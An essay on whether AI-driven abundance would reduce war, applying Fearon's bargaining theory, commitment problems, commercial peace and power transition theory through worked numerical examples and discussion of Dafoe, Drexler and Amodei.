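# Would AI-Driven Abundance Reduce War and Power Struggles? The View from International Relations Theory

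## Why states fight when a deal would serve both better

Advanced AI may make the world far richer, and some people who expect this also expect it to make the world more peaceful. They reason that states and factions fight over scarce things, so if machines can supply most of what people want, there will be little left worth fighting for. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. AGI might bring abundance, meaning a very large rise in total output, regardless of who ends up with it.

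Whether AI-driven abundance would reduce war depends on what causes war, and three bodies of international relations theory bear on that question. The bargaining theory of war treats fighting as a failure to reach a deal or to keep one. Power transition theory holds that major war is most likely when a rising state nears or overtakes the dominant one. Commercial peace theory holds that trade, investment and modern production make war less likely. This section starts with bargaining theory because the other two can be stated in its terms.

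### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have done better to agree at the outset to whatever settlement the war ends in. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what prevented that deal, and Fearon thought several familiar explanations fail to do so. One is that no world government exists to stop states from attacking each other. But a state that is free to attack still has no reason to fight if it can get the same result through a deal. Another is that a state expected to gain more from war than it would lose, but a deal could have given it the gain without the loss.

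In a simple model, two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of territory. A gets x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also loses A c_A and B c_B, both greater than zero. A's expected return from war is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B.

A prefers peace whenever x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers peace whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently, whenever x is less than p + c_B. Both states therefore prefer peace whenever A's share, x, is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the war they avoid.

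Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cause losses of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B. War is then worth 0.60 to A and 0.15 to B, and it would destroy the remaining 0.25. Any share for A between 0.60 and 0.85 leaves both better off than fighting. If A currently holds only half the territory, it would rather fight than accept that, but B would rather move the border than fight, so the border moves and peace holds. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, points out that even a state certain to lose has something to bargain with. If A is sure to win but would lose 0.10 by fighting, it might settle for nine tenths of the territory and let B keep the rest.

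The result depends on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thought especially strong. The states must accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half of the stake. Finally, the stake must be divisible.

Divisibility looks the most doubtful, since two princes cannot sit on one throne, and a quarrel over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. But Fearon gave indivisible stakes less weight than other causes. Most disputes have many parts, and states can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done with construction contracts. Fearon suspected that when leaders insist something cannot be shared,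 the obstacle is usually domestic politics or similar pressures rather than the thing itself.

### Private information and bluffing

If acceptable deals exist, states must sometimes fail to reach them. One reason is private information, meaning what leaders know about their own forces and willingness to fight that their rivals do not.

The costs are the same as in the example above, but now nobody is sure how strong A is. A may be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. A thinks it is 90% likely that A is strong, while B thinks it is only 20% likely. A therefore puts its chance of victory at 0.75 and will not settle for less than 0.65. B puts A's chance at 0.40 and will not concede more than 0.55, so no border satisfies both. In Slantchev's general version, war follows when the gap between the two beliefs (here 0.7), multiplied by the difference between the strong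 and weak cases (here 0.5), exceeds the total cost of fighting. The product here is 0.35, which exceeds the total cost of 0.25. An untested technology that might prove decisive in battle increases the difference between the two cases, so a modest disagreement can then be enough to cause war.

States can also fight when they agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose A and B have even chances of winning a prize worth 1. War would cost A 0.10 and B either 0.10 or 0.40, with both equally likely, and A can't tell which. A can demand 0.60, which B will accept in either case, or 0.90, which B will accept only if its cost is high. The larger demand gives A 0.90 half the time and a war worth 0.40 the other half, for an average of 0.65. Since that is more than 0.60, A makes the larger demand despite knowing it carries a 50% chance of war.

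State A can't learn state B's costs of fighting by asking, because A knows that B would give the same answer whether they were high or low. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A threat is believable only if a bluffer would not dare to make it, such as a mobilization that itself brings war closer.

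A strong state, by contrast, may hide its strength. In 1950 the United States looked hard for signs that China would fight if American forces invaded North Korea, and found none. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, marching only at night. Slantchev argues that revealing them would probably have kept the Americans out, but it might instead have led American bombers to attack them when they had no air cover.

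Fearon noted a weakness in this part of the theory. If secrets about military strength often caused wars, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that they were more likely to lose than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's will to fight. He allowed that in judging strength, the difficulty of assessing a complicated situation might matter more than secrecy.

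### Commitment problems

Even when two states both know the odds and costs of war and can see which deals would be better for both, they may still fight if one will later have reason to break the deal and nothing can stop it. Fearon illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. The usual remedy, rewarding good faith and punishing bad, does not help because a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot punish the betrayal.

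An advantage from striking first puts states in this position. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and only 0.4 if B does, with costs of 0.10 and 0.15 as before. A will refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.60, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55. Many divisions would leave both better off than war, but every one gives at least one state a reason to attack. A war is preemptive if a state starts it because it thinks it is about to be attacked. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought it more likely that these advantages shrink the range of safe deals and so make the other causes of war more dangerous.

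He considered preventive war the more common case. Here a state attacks now because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. The cause is a power shift, which changes each side's chance of winning a war and so what each can demand in peace. The rising state would promise to keep its later demands modest in exchange for being left alone while it is weak, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. On this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not expect an invasion. Whether this fear leads to war depends on the size of the shift, the losses from fighting and the weight that states give to the future.

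The same difficulty arises when the object in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. A war would harm Finland far more than losing the islands, but the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the concession would have left them weaker against any further demand.

Slantchev adds a third cause, the expense of keeping up forces to deter the other side in peacetime. If that expense over many years exceeds the cost of one war that would end the rivalry, the bargaining range may disappear.

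### The size of the prize

Private information and commitment problems do not depend on how much there is to divide. Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with a split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. If the sum were only $10 and fighting cost $2, both would still do better with a split between $3 and $7. But if both are certain of winning the $100, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy them. Raising the sum to $1,000 and the cost of fighting to $200 would not help, because each would then expect $800.

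This theory therefore implies that abundance alone would not end war, because scarcity alone does not explain it. Scarcity could still lead to war if states were willing to gamble, which the theory assumes they are not. If two groups each need six sacks of grain to survive the winter and only ten exist, an even split starves both, and a fight that one of them will win may look better. Abundance would prevent that kind of war, but the great powers of this century seem unlikely to find themselves in that position.

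Abundance could also raise or lower the cost of war relative to what it can win, which is how Fearon defines costs in his model. If the $100 becomes $1,000 while fighting still costs each side $20, the range of deals both sides prefer to war shrinks from 40% of the total to 4% ($480 to $520), and a narrow range is easier to miss. But if rich societies have more to lose from war and less use for what they could seize, the range widens.

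Fearon's model treats each state as a single rational actor. He set aside wars that result from irrationality and wars that leaders choose because other people will suffer the consequences, though he did not deny that both are important. Greater national wealth would not obviously prevent either kind.

### Dafoe's research agenda

Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, brought much of this reasoning into the discussion of AI. He had earlier studied why war has declined and how reputation and honor drive war. In an interview published in May 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he said that nuclear energy was useful but not crucially so, while AI looked more like a new electricity. He saw AI's "economic bounty" as a difficulty because the greater a technology's potential benefits, the stronger the incentive to develop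 it and the harder it is to govern.

Three months later, Dafoe (2018) named four sources of catastrophic risk in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field: lasting totalitarian rule, superhuman AI that does not share human values, competition so intense that everyone gradually gives up what they care about to keep pace, and great-power war, possibly nuclear. Dafoe wrote that advanced AI could create extreme first-strike advantages, power shifts or new destructive capabilities, any of which could tempt a great power into preventive war.

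Power shifts fit Fearon's account of preventive war, and first-strike advantages fall under what he calls preemption. New destructive capabilities are harder to classify. If they make war worse for both sides, they widen the bargaining range and should discourage fighting. But if only one side is about to get them, the other has a reason to attack, so they are then another kind of power shift.

The agenda also offers six conjectures about what makes states more likely to cooperate over transformative AI. The first three are that they see a strong common interest in cooperating, already trust each other, and agree on what counts as compliance. The others are that anyone can check compliance quickly and publicly, that a state that keeps its word risks little if another cheats, and that the temptation to cheat is otherwise small. Abundance most directly affects the common interest, since it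 raises the gains from cooperating. The other conditions mostly concern whether a state can rely on its partner. Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other domains on the last four, though he hoped that technical work could improve verification and reduce the risk from another state's cheating.

He was more hopeful about trust, because relations between China and the West were then cooperative by the standards of past arms races. That judgment has held up poorly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the editors describe US–China strategic competition as intensifying.

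Dafoe expected economic reasoning to matter most while AI brings no strategic military benefit. Once it does, he wrote, security concerns will probably dominate economic ones or at least heavily shape them. If he is right, a government deciding whether to share AI would consider what a rival could do with the same systems, not only the income it could gain.

The agenda poses questions but builds no model. It never cites Fearon and uses the phrase "commitment problems" only twice, once in a hopeful suggestion that AI-adjudicated contracts might bind states to their promises. Others have since made the connection explicit. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two causes to states racing toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI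 systems. Fearon also wrote on AGI for the 2025 volume.

Dafoe ends by calling for a simple and appealing vision of what cooperation could bring. Since everyone stands to gain so much, he argues, it is foolish to squabble over relative gains (what a state gains compared with a rival) if doing so makes safe development less likely. In a footnote he suggests calling the vision "Paretotopia", apparently after the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This advice is hard to fault, but war is foolish in the same sense, and Fearon's puzzle is that states may fight even when they fully understand this. Dafoe himself defines a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage. A government that expects its rival to use a lead against it has reason to care who is ahead, however rich both become.

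## Does greater wealth remove the reasons to fight?

### The abundance argument

The engineer Eric Drexler has made perhaps the fullest case for the vision that Dafoe called Paretotopia. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk given in London, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if AI gave the world a thousand times its present resources. An essay of the same title, published in August 2024, returns to the question. Drexler assumes that AI will multiply total output soon enough for today's leaders to plan around it. He argues that aiming for a reasonable share is better than gambling on getting everything, because each further unit of wealth matters less to its owner than the last, and anyone who tries to take everything risks losing what they could have had safely.

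Suppose two parties each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows to 1.5 and one party takes 90% of it, the other has 0.15, down from 0.5. If the total grows to 1,000 and one party takes 90%, the other has 100, 200 times what it started with. In the talk, Drexler imagined a future in which billionaires remained the richest and built starships, while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. Fighting over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd, he said.

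Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to bring great gains in health and wealth. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he saw no strong reason to think it would favor peace as it should favor health, because conflict is adversarial and AI can help every side. He recalled that people at the start of the twentieth century thought they had put war behind them, and that American policymakers later expected trade to liberalize China as it grew richer. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the earlier one as suggesting that AI could contribute to global peace. That description is compatible with his earlier doubt, since AI could contribute to peace without making it likely.

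### Diminishing returns and wants that can be filled

The argument depends heavily on the second premise, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state can either accept a guaranteed share of the world's wealth or fight for all of it, with a 50% chance of winning everything and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. It values wealth at the square root of the amount, so four times as much wealth is worth only twice as much to it. If the total is T, fighting is worth ½√T, and so is a guaranteed quarter of the total, since √(T/4) = ½√T. The state will therefore fight if offered less than a quarter, whether the total is 10 or 1,000. Growth doesn't make it accept a smaller share, even though each extra unit of wealth matters less to it than the last.

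Now suppose the state's wants can be filled. It values an amount of wealth x at 1 − e^(−x/20), which rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. For this state, fighting for a total of 10 is worth as much as receiving 44% of it for certain. For a total of 100 the figure is 14%, and for 1,000 it is 1.4%. In the last two cases the state would accept about 14 units rather than fight, because 14 units give it half the satisfaction that any amount of wealth could provide. The abundance argument depends on wants that can be filled in this way, and diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that they can be.

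Drexler's own model values wealth logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same. Raising one's share from 50% to 90% is therefore equally valuable whatever the total. Drexler concedes this in a footnote but replies that the model fails to capture how people value wealth. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care far more about reaching $200,000 than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year. That seems right for personal consumption but less obviously so for governments, which can always use more wealth to expand their armies.

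The reply also holds only if leaders face the whole expansion as one decision, and Drexler says that incremental decisions would be different. If the thousandfold growth took several decades, governments might face a long run of disputes over gains of 50% or less.

Logarithmic utility can still support the argument if war puts the growth itself at risk. Suppose a state with wealth of 0.5 can either accept half of a future total of 1,000 or fight for 90% of it. If the loser would still get 10%, the state should fight only if its chance of winning exceeds 73%, whatever the total. But if the loser would miss the growth and stay at 0.5, the threshold is 92%. With a future total of 1.5, that threshold would be only 41%. The prospect of abundance makes this state more cautious because it has more to lose by fighting.

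How much a war would destroy therefore matters a good deal. In Fearon's model with risk-neutral states, if a war would destroy a quarter of the total, the bargaining range is also a quarter of the total, whether that total is 10 or 1,000. Growth widens the range as a share of the total only if war would destroy a larger fraction of what richer societies have.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

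Producing more does not increase the supply of some things states want. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on having more of it than others do, and status is the usual example. Even if AI made every country rich, only one could be the leading power, and two governments could not both have final authority over the same island. Drexler accepts that the value people place on power over others remains a problem, though he thinks great wealth would ease quarrels about status somewhat. He also expects software, designs and other goods that everyone can use at once to matter more.

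Territory illustrates the difficulty. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, discusses a 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed their existing border. Both countries benefited from the goodwill it produced, but Miller treats that benefit as separate from the division of the land, in which China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted.

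Greater wealth could fund larger payments for giving up such claims. But the invented example points to a difficulty that Drexler's essay does not discuss. If wants can be filled, money is a poor way to compensate a state that is already rich. On the scale that levels off, 10 extra units are worth 0.31 to a state that has 5 and only 0.003 to a state that has 100. No payment could add more than 0.007 for the second state. So although satiation makes it easier to agree on how to divide wealth, it may make it harder to buy a settlement over anything else. But people in the rich state have comfortable lives to lose, which may deter the state from fighting over the island at all.

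Security is the most serious exception. If two rivals both become a thousand times richer and spend the same share of their income on weapons, neither is necessarily safer. Much of the new wealth could go into keeping up with the other side, which is one way to arrive at what Dafoe called value erosion. Drexler argues that good enough defenses could keep states secure even when their resources are very unequal, so one state's wealth need not threaten another. He considers this point central but says a full treatment is beyond the scope of his essay. A May 2025 post in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, argues that radical uncertainty about AI's military uses favors cooperation over trying to win an arms race. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not show that defense will have the advantage.

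International relations scholars argued over a version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), proposed that a state judges a deal by U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds the gap. He expected k to be low between close allies and high between likely enemies. Suppose a deal brings one state 50 and its partner 500. If k is 0.05, the first state values the deal at 27.5 and accepts. If k is 0.2, it values the deal at −40 and refuses. Multiplying both gains by ten lowers that −40 to −400, so greater abundance makes the deal even less acceptable to a state with the higher k.

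Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained the same behavior without assuming that states mind being behind. The states in his model care only about their own wealth. When a state would lose little by going to war, though, it may use a larger gain from a deal to attack its partner later, so the partner refuses the deal. When states would lose too much by fighting, neither can use a lead this way, and they cooperate. On Powell's account, whether abundance calms rivals depends less on how rich they are than on whether AI makes force more useful.

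Some writing on AI assumes the answer. The Metasophist's blog essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* assumes that states maximize relative power and put security ahead of prosperity, though it acknowledges that American and European policy toward China in the 1990s and 2000s did not fit this pattern. Under that assumption, abundance can hardly affect whether states fight. Powell's model is more useful because it indicates when states would have these priorities.

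### Trade as a cost of war and as a signal

Commercial peace theory concerns how states earn their wealth and whether war would interrupt those earnings. Norman Angell gave the idea its best-known form in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that modern wealth rests on credit and commerce, so a conqueror who confiscated it would destroy much of its value and damage his own economy. Angell thought war had become futile, though he is often misread as saying it had become impossible.

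In the bargaining model, lost trade is an extra cost of war, so it widens the range of deals both sides would accept. But Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argue in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that this will usually fail to prevent disputes. James Morrow, who independently developed a similar argument, pointed out that whatever discourages one side from fighting encourages the other to push harder.

An earlier example can test this claim. State A did not know whether war would cost B 0.10 or 0.40 of a prize worth 1. It demanded 0.90 and accepted a 50% risk of war. If war would also cost each side 0.04 in lost trade, A raises its demand to 0.94 and the risk stays at 50%. But if each side would lose 0.10 in trade, A does better to demand 0.70, which B will accept whichever cost it faces. In this example, lost trade prevents war only if the loss is large enough.

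Trade may also be partly a result of peace, because firms may avoid trading with countries that they expect their own country to fight. Katherine Barbieri and Jack Levy found that states often keep trading with an enemy during a war, so the losses may be smaller than Angell supposed. Still, most of the statistical studies that Gartzke and colleagues reviewed linked trade to fewer disputes. They attribute the opposite finding in Barbieri's earlier work to how she measured interdependence.

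Their alternative is that open markets help states show resolve. When a leader threatens a rival, nervous investors move their money abroad or demand higher returns. A leader who was bluffing would be reluctant to accept these losses, so persisting with the threat gives the rival evidence that it is serious before any fighting starts. This would reduce wars caused by private information. It would not solve a commitment problem, because knowing that a rival is determined does not make its promises about the future more believable.

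Dafoe and Kelsey (2014), in *Observing the capitalist peace*, looked for this mechanism in six cases where it should have been easiest to see. They searched media reports and government documents for signs that the people involved had judged resolve by market losses. They concluded that such signaling may operate in major conflicts but probably explains little of the link between open capital markets and peace.

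Scholars disagree about whether wealth makes states more peaceful. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) compared pairs of states year by year over several decades after the Second World War to see which ones got into militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war. He found fewer disputes between states with developed economies, open financial markets and similar foreign policy interests. Once he took these factors into account, democracy no longer explained the peace between democracies.

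Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced that last result to choices in the analysis, which left out observations from before 1966 and others involving certain communist countries, controlled for region, and handled the passage of time incorrectly. Kosuke Imai and James Lo reached a similar view in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*. They found that, of Gartzke's variables, only financial openness was associated strongly enough with both democracy and disputes to account for the whole democratic peace, and only in the 1980s.

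These critiques defend the importance of democracy, but they do not show that markets are irrelevant. Dafoe and Kelsey themselves start from the finding that countries with open capital markets fight less. The cause of this correlation is unclear, and the evidence for it comes from economies that ran on human labor.

### Whether conquest pays

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) disputes Angell's claim that conquest no longer pays. Liberman examined occupations of industrial countries, including Nazi rule in western Europe and Soviet rule in the east. He found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal of wealth, partly because modern economies make people easier to monitor and coerce.

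Stephen Brooks, in *Producing Security* (2005), replied that production has since changed. Multinational firms now spread production of a single product across many countries, so a conqueror would capture only part of a supply chain. Advanced economies also depend on skilled and inventive people, who may leave or work badly under occupation. Brooks thought this applied mainly to the most advanced countries and that conquest could still be profitable elsewhere.

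### The hard case of 1914

The First World War is evidence against the theory that commerce prevents war, because the European powers had traded and invested heavily in each other beforehand. Britain was Germany's largest export market. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu answered in 2012 that the war began among the less integrated powers in the east, Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, and that alliances then drew in the others. If so, the war is weaker evidence against the theory, but strong commercial ties still did not keep Britain and Germany out of a war that began elsewhere.

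Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) proposes that expectations about future trade matter more than current trade levels. A state that depends on imports has reason to keep the peace while it expects them to continue. If it expects a rival to cut them off, the same dependence becomes a reason to fight. In a hypothetical case, continued trade is worth 10 to a state and being cut off is worth −15. Peace is then worth 7.5 if the state thinks trade has a 90% chance of continuing, but −7.5 if it thinks the chance is 30%. At −7.5, a war with an expected value of −5 looks better.

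Copeland argues that German leaders before 1914 feared losing access to markets and raw materials controlled by other empires. Japan in 1941 is a clearer case, since it depended on American oil and attacked after the United States cut off the supply. Germany's commercial fears are hard to separate from its fear of Russia's growing army, and historians still dispute how much each contributed.

### What AI would change

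These theories describe economies that need large numbers of workers, so applying them to advanced AI is largely inference. Conquest might become more rewarding, because an economy run by AI would hold more of its wealth in chips and power plants, which a conqueror could use with less cooperation from the local population. Suppose two states have even chances of winning a war over wealth totaling 100. If only 60 survives conquest, fighting is worth 30 to each, and any split that gives each state between 30 and 70 can keep the peace. If automated industry keeps running and 90 survives, fighting is worth 45 to each, and the range narrows to between 45 and 55.

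However, the defender could destroy its own equipment, and a captured data center would lose value without new chips from a supply chain that still crosses many borders. Brooks's argument would therefore still partly hold until a single country could make everything it needed. Concentrated physical wealth is also easy to bomb. If both sides are equally exposed, both would lose more in a war, but a state that is falling behind could also damage its rival's economy without occupying anything.

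AI might also make states more self-sufficient by helping them produce at home what they now import. By Angell's reasoning, they would then lose less by fighting and so have less reason for restraint. Copeland's theory implies the opposite effect, because states that have less to fear from being cut off from trade have less reason to attack. Signaling would probably weaken if governments or a few domestic firms owned most of the new wealth, since less private capital could flee in a crisis.

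Before any country became self-sufficient, states would depend heavily on whoever supplied the chips. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies use this dependence by securing its own supply chain and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it, until even its adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Copeland's theory suggests that blocking access could be dangerous, because a government that expects to remain cut off from the world's most valuable technology has less to lose by fighting. The offer of benefits could reduce that danger, but only if the adversary believed that the coalition would keep sharing them after the adversary had given up the means to compete.

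## Promises that a rising power cannot be held to

Amodei's coalition would have to keep sharing AI's benefits with countries that could no longer force it to. Any state about to become much stronger than its rivals has the same difficulty reassuring them. Scholars studied the dangers of rising powers for decades before they described the problem this way.

### Power transitions and the historical record

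In his textbook *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that peace is safest when one state is much stronger than any challenger. War becomes likely when a large country industrializes, catches up with the leading state and resents an international order it did little to shape. A rising state satisfied with that order has little reason to fight.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output as the measure of power. Among the strongest states, they found wars only where one was overtaking another, and about half of those overtakings led to war. Later scholars have disputed the claim that these wars happened only during overtakings. In *Roundtable XII-2* by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), which discusses Steve Chan's book on the subject, Jack Levy agrees with Chan that many great-power wars have happened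 without a power transition.

Levy also notes that the theory's supporters have not settled who starts these wars, or when. Organski thought the challenger attacks before it catches up, while he and Kugler later concluded that it attacks afterward. A challenger that attacks early will probably lose, so it would do better to wait. The leading state can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack first. In Levy's view, the theory lacks an account of bargaining that would explain how a change in power leads to war.

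Graham Allison of Harvard brought the idea to a wide audience as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. His *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (Belfer Center, 2015) lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war.

That figure depends heavily on which cases Allison includes. MacDougall (2017), reviewing Allison's *Destined for War*, notes that the count was earlier 11 of 15 and that Allison later swapped one peaceful case for another. The project also listed 14 further candidates, of which seven led to war and seven did not. Adding them all would lower the share from 75% to 63%. Researchers at New York University trying to replicate the study observed that it never formally defines a "rising" or a "ruling" power. The essay *Thucydides'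 Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts the same 16 cases by whether alliances were involved, and finds war in nine of the ten with alliances and three of the six without. Sixteen cases are too few to show which explanation is right or to usefully estimate the odds of war between the United States and China.

In one of the peaceful cases, Spain's discoveries in the Americas in the 1490s threatened Portugal's lead in exploration and trade, and the two came close to war. The Treaty of Tordesillas divided the new lands between them in 1494, and it held even after Spain's half turned out to be much better. The Belfer Center gives much of the credit to the pope, who could threaten either monarch with excommunication. Spain and Portugal had an outside enforcer they both feared, which most rivals lack.

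### Why the weaker side fears the peace

Fearon argued that unequal growth can cause a war only if the rising state is also unable to commit now to how it will act later. His model of preventive war shows when this inability leads its rival to attack.

The model extends the single bargain described earlier to infinitely many periods. In each period the states divide something worth 1, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. The rising state, A, makes a demand, and the declining state, B, either accepts or fights. A would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and with a higher probability, p₂, in every later one. War costs B an amount c_B. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one.

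From the second period on, A will demand p₂ + c_B(1 − δ), which leaves B just willing to accept. All A can do to make up for this is let B have everything in the first period. B still does better to attack at once if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and δ is 0.9. The left side is then 0.04, and B attacks unless war would cost it at least 4, a large share of the 10 that the entire future of the prize is worth. If δ is 0.8, the left side is negative and B never attacks. A patient state is harder to buy off because it gives more weight to what it will lose later, relative to what it receives today.

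B fears the settlement it would have to accept later rather than an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody in Washington thought that Iraq would invade the United States, even if it went on from Kuwait to take Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil.

The leaders of Germany and Austria-Hungary similarly feared Russia's growing power in 1914. A stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary from within, even if it never attacked. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thought such a deal so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He added that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so fear of its growth probably made them more willing to risk war but was not enough to make them want one.

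Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that the same mechanism underlies preventive wars, preemptive wars and wars over strategic territory. In his model, two actors divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period, and actor 1 is growing stronger. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what actors 1 and 2 could each secure by force in period t. B is now the present value of the whole stream rather than a state, and δ is still the discount factor.

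Actor 1 can hand over everything in the current period. In the next, though, it will never settle for less than M₁(t + 1), because it could get that much by fighting. The most it can credibly promise from then on is therefore B − M₁(t + 1). Actor 2 fights if this promise and the present payment together are worth less to it than M₂(t), which happens when:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

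The left side of the condition measures how much stronger actor 1 is about to become, and the right side is what the two actors would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of the benefits and both actors are very patient, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in actor 1's chance of winning. If war would destroy 20% of the benefits, actor 2 will fight rather than accept an increase of more than 25 percentage points in one period. If the same increase is spread over many periods, the condition may never hold, because actor 1 can compensate actor 2 in each period.

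Neither condition depends on parity. A state whose chance of winning a war is about to jump from 0.1 to 0.4 may provoke an attack while it is still much weaker than its rival, whereas a state that overtakes its rival slowly may never provoke one. This substantially changes power transition theory by making the speed of a rise more important than the ranking it produces.

### When the total is about to grow

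In Powell's model, the benefits are the same size in every period. People who expect AI to bring abundance think the benefits will grow, and that growth can make the problem worse, as another invented example shows.

A declining state and a rising state have a total of 1 to divide today and V to divide tomorrow. A war today would destroy 20% of both totals, and the winner would take the rest. The declining state would win today with probability 0.5, so war today is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 + V), or 0.4(1 + V), to it. If it waits, its probability of winning falls to 0.1, and tomorrow's settlement will give it only what it could expect from fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 × V, or 0.08V. The best possible peace, in which it also receives all of today's total, is therefore worth 1 + 0.08V to it.

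| Tomorrow's total | Declining state's chance of winning tomorrow | Value to it of war today | Value to it of the best peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

If the total stays at 1, the declining state keeps the peace even though it will become weaker. It also keeps the peace if the total grows to 10 but its strength does not change. If the total grows and power shifts, then with these numbers it attacks whenever tomorrow's total, V, exceeds 1.875. The rising state can hand over only today's total before it is strong enough to go back on a deal, and that transfer matters less the larger tomorrow's total is.

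Both states would gain from a binding agreement. If the rising state could commit to handing over all of today's 1 and 40% of tomorrow's 10, the declining state would get 5 and the rising state 6, whereas war would give each an average of 4.4. But the rising state could get 72% of tomorrow's total by fighting then, so it cannot credibly promise its rival more than 28%. Even if the declining state were sure of that 28%, it would attack once V exceeded 5.

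The example assumes that whoever wins the war will still enjoy most of the growth. If a war today would prevent the growth and leave tomorrow's total at 1, fighting would be worth only 0.8 to the declining state, while peace would still be worth 1.8. The prospect of abundance would then discourage war. Its effect therefore depends largely on whether a war would destroy the industries that abundance requires or only change who owns them.

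Wants that can be satisfied do not solve the problem by themselves. Suppose tomorrow's total is 1,000 units and the declining state values wealth on the scale used earlier, which levels off as wealth increases. It would accept about 14 units in all rather than fight today. A rising state whose own wants were satisfied would hardly notice losing so small a share. But if it drove the hardest bargain it could, the declining state would end up with only about 3 units, so the declining state would still attack unless it trusted the rising state not to bargain that hard. Satiation makes a generous promise easy to keep, so even a small incentive, such as goodwill or reputation, might be enough. Satiation helps less if the rising state wants control or security, since it may then squeeze its rival for reasons unrelated to wealth.

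### How a rising state might avoid the problem

In the models so far, the rising state cannot avoid becoming stronger. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why it would not limit its own strength if its growth might provoke an attack. He proved that in a model like Fearon's, states that can bargain over power itself never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. In the example with a total of 10, the declining state would keep the peace if the rising state left it with a 0.425 chance of winning a war tomorrow. The rising state would then keep 6.6, one and a half times what it could expect from war.

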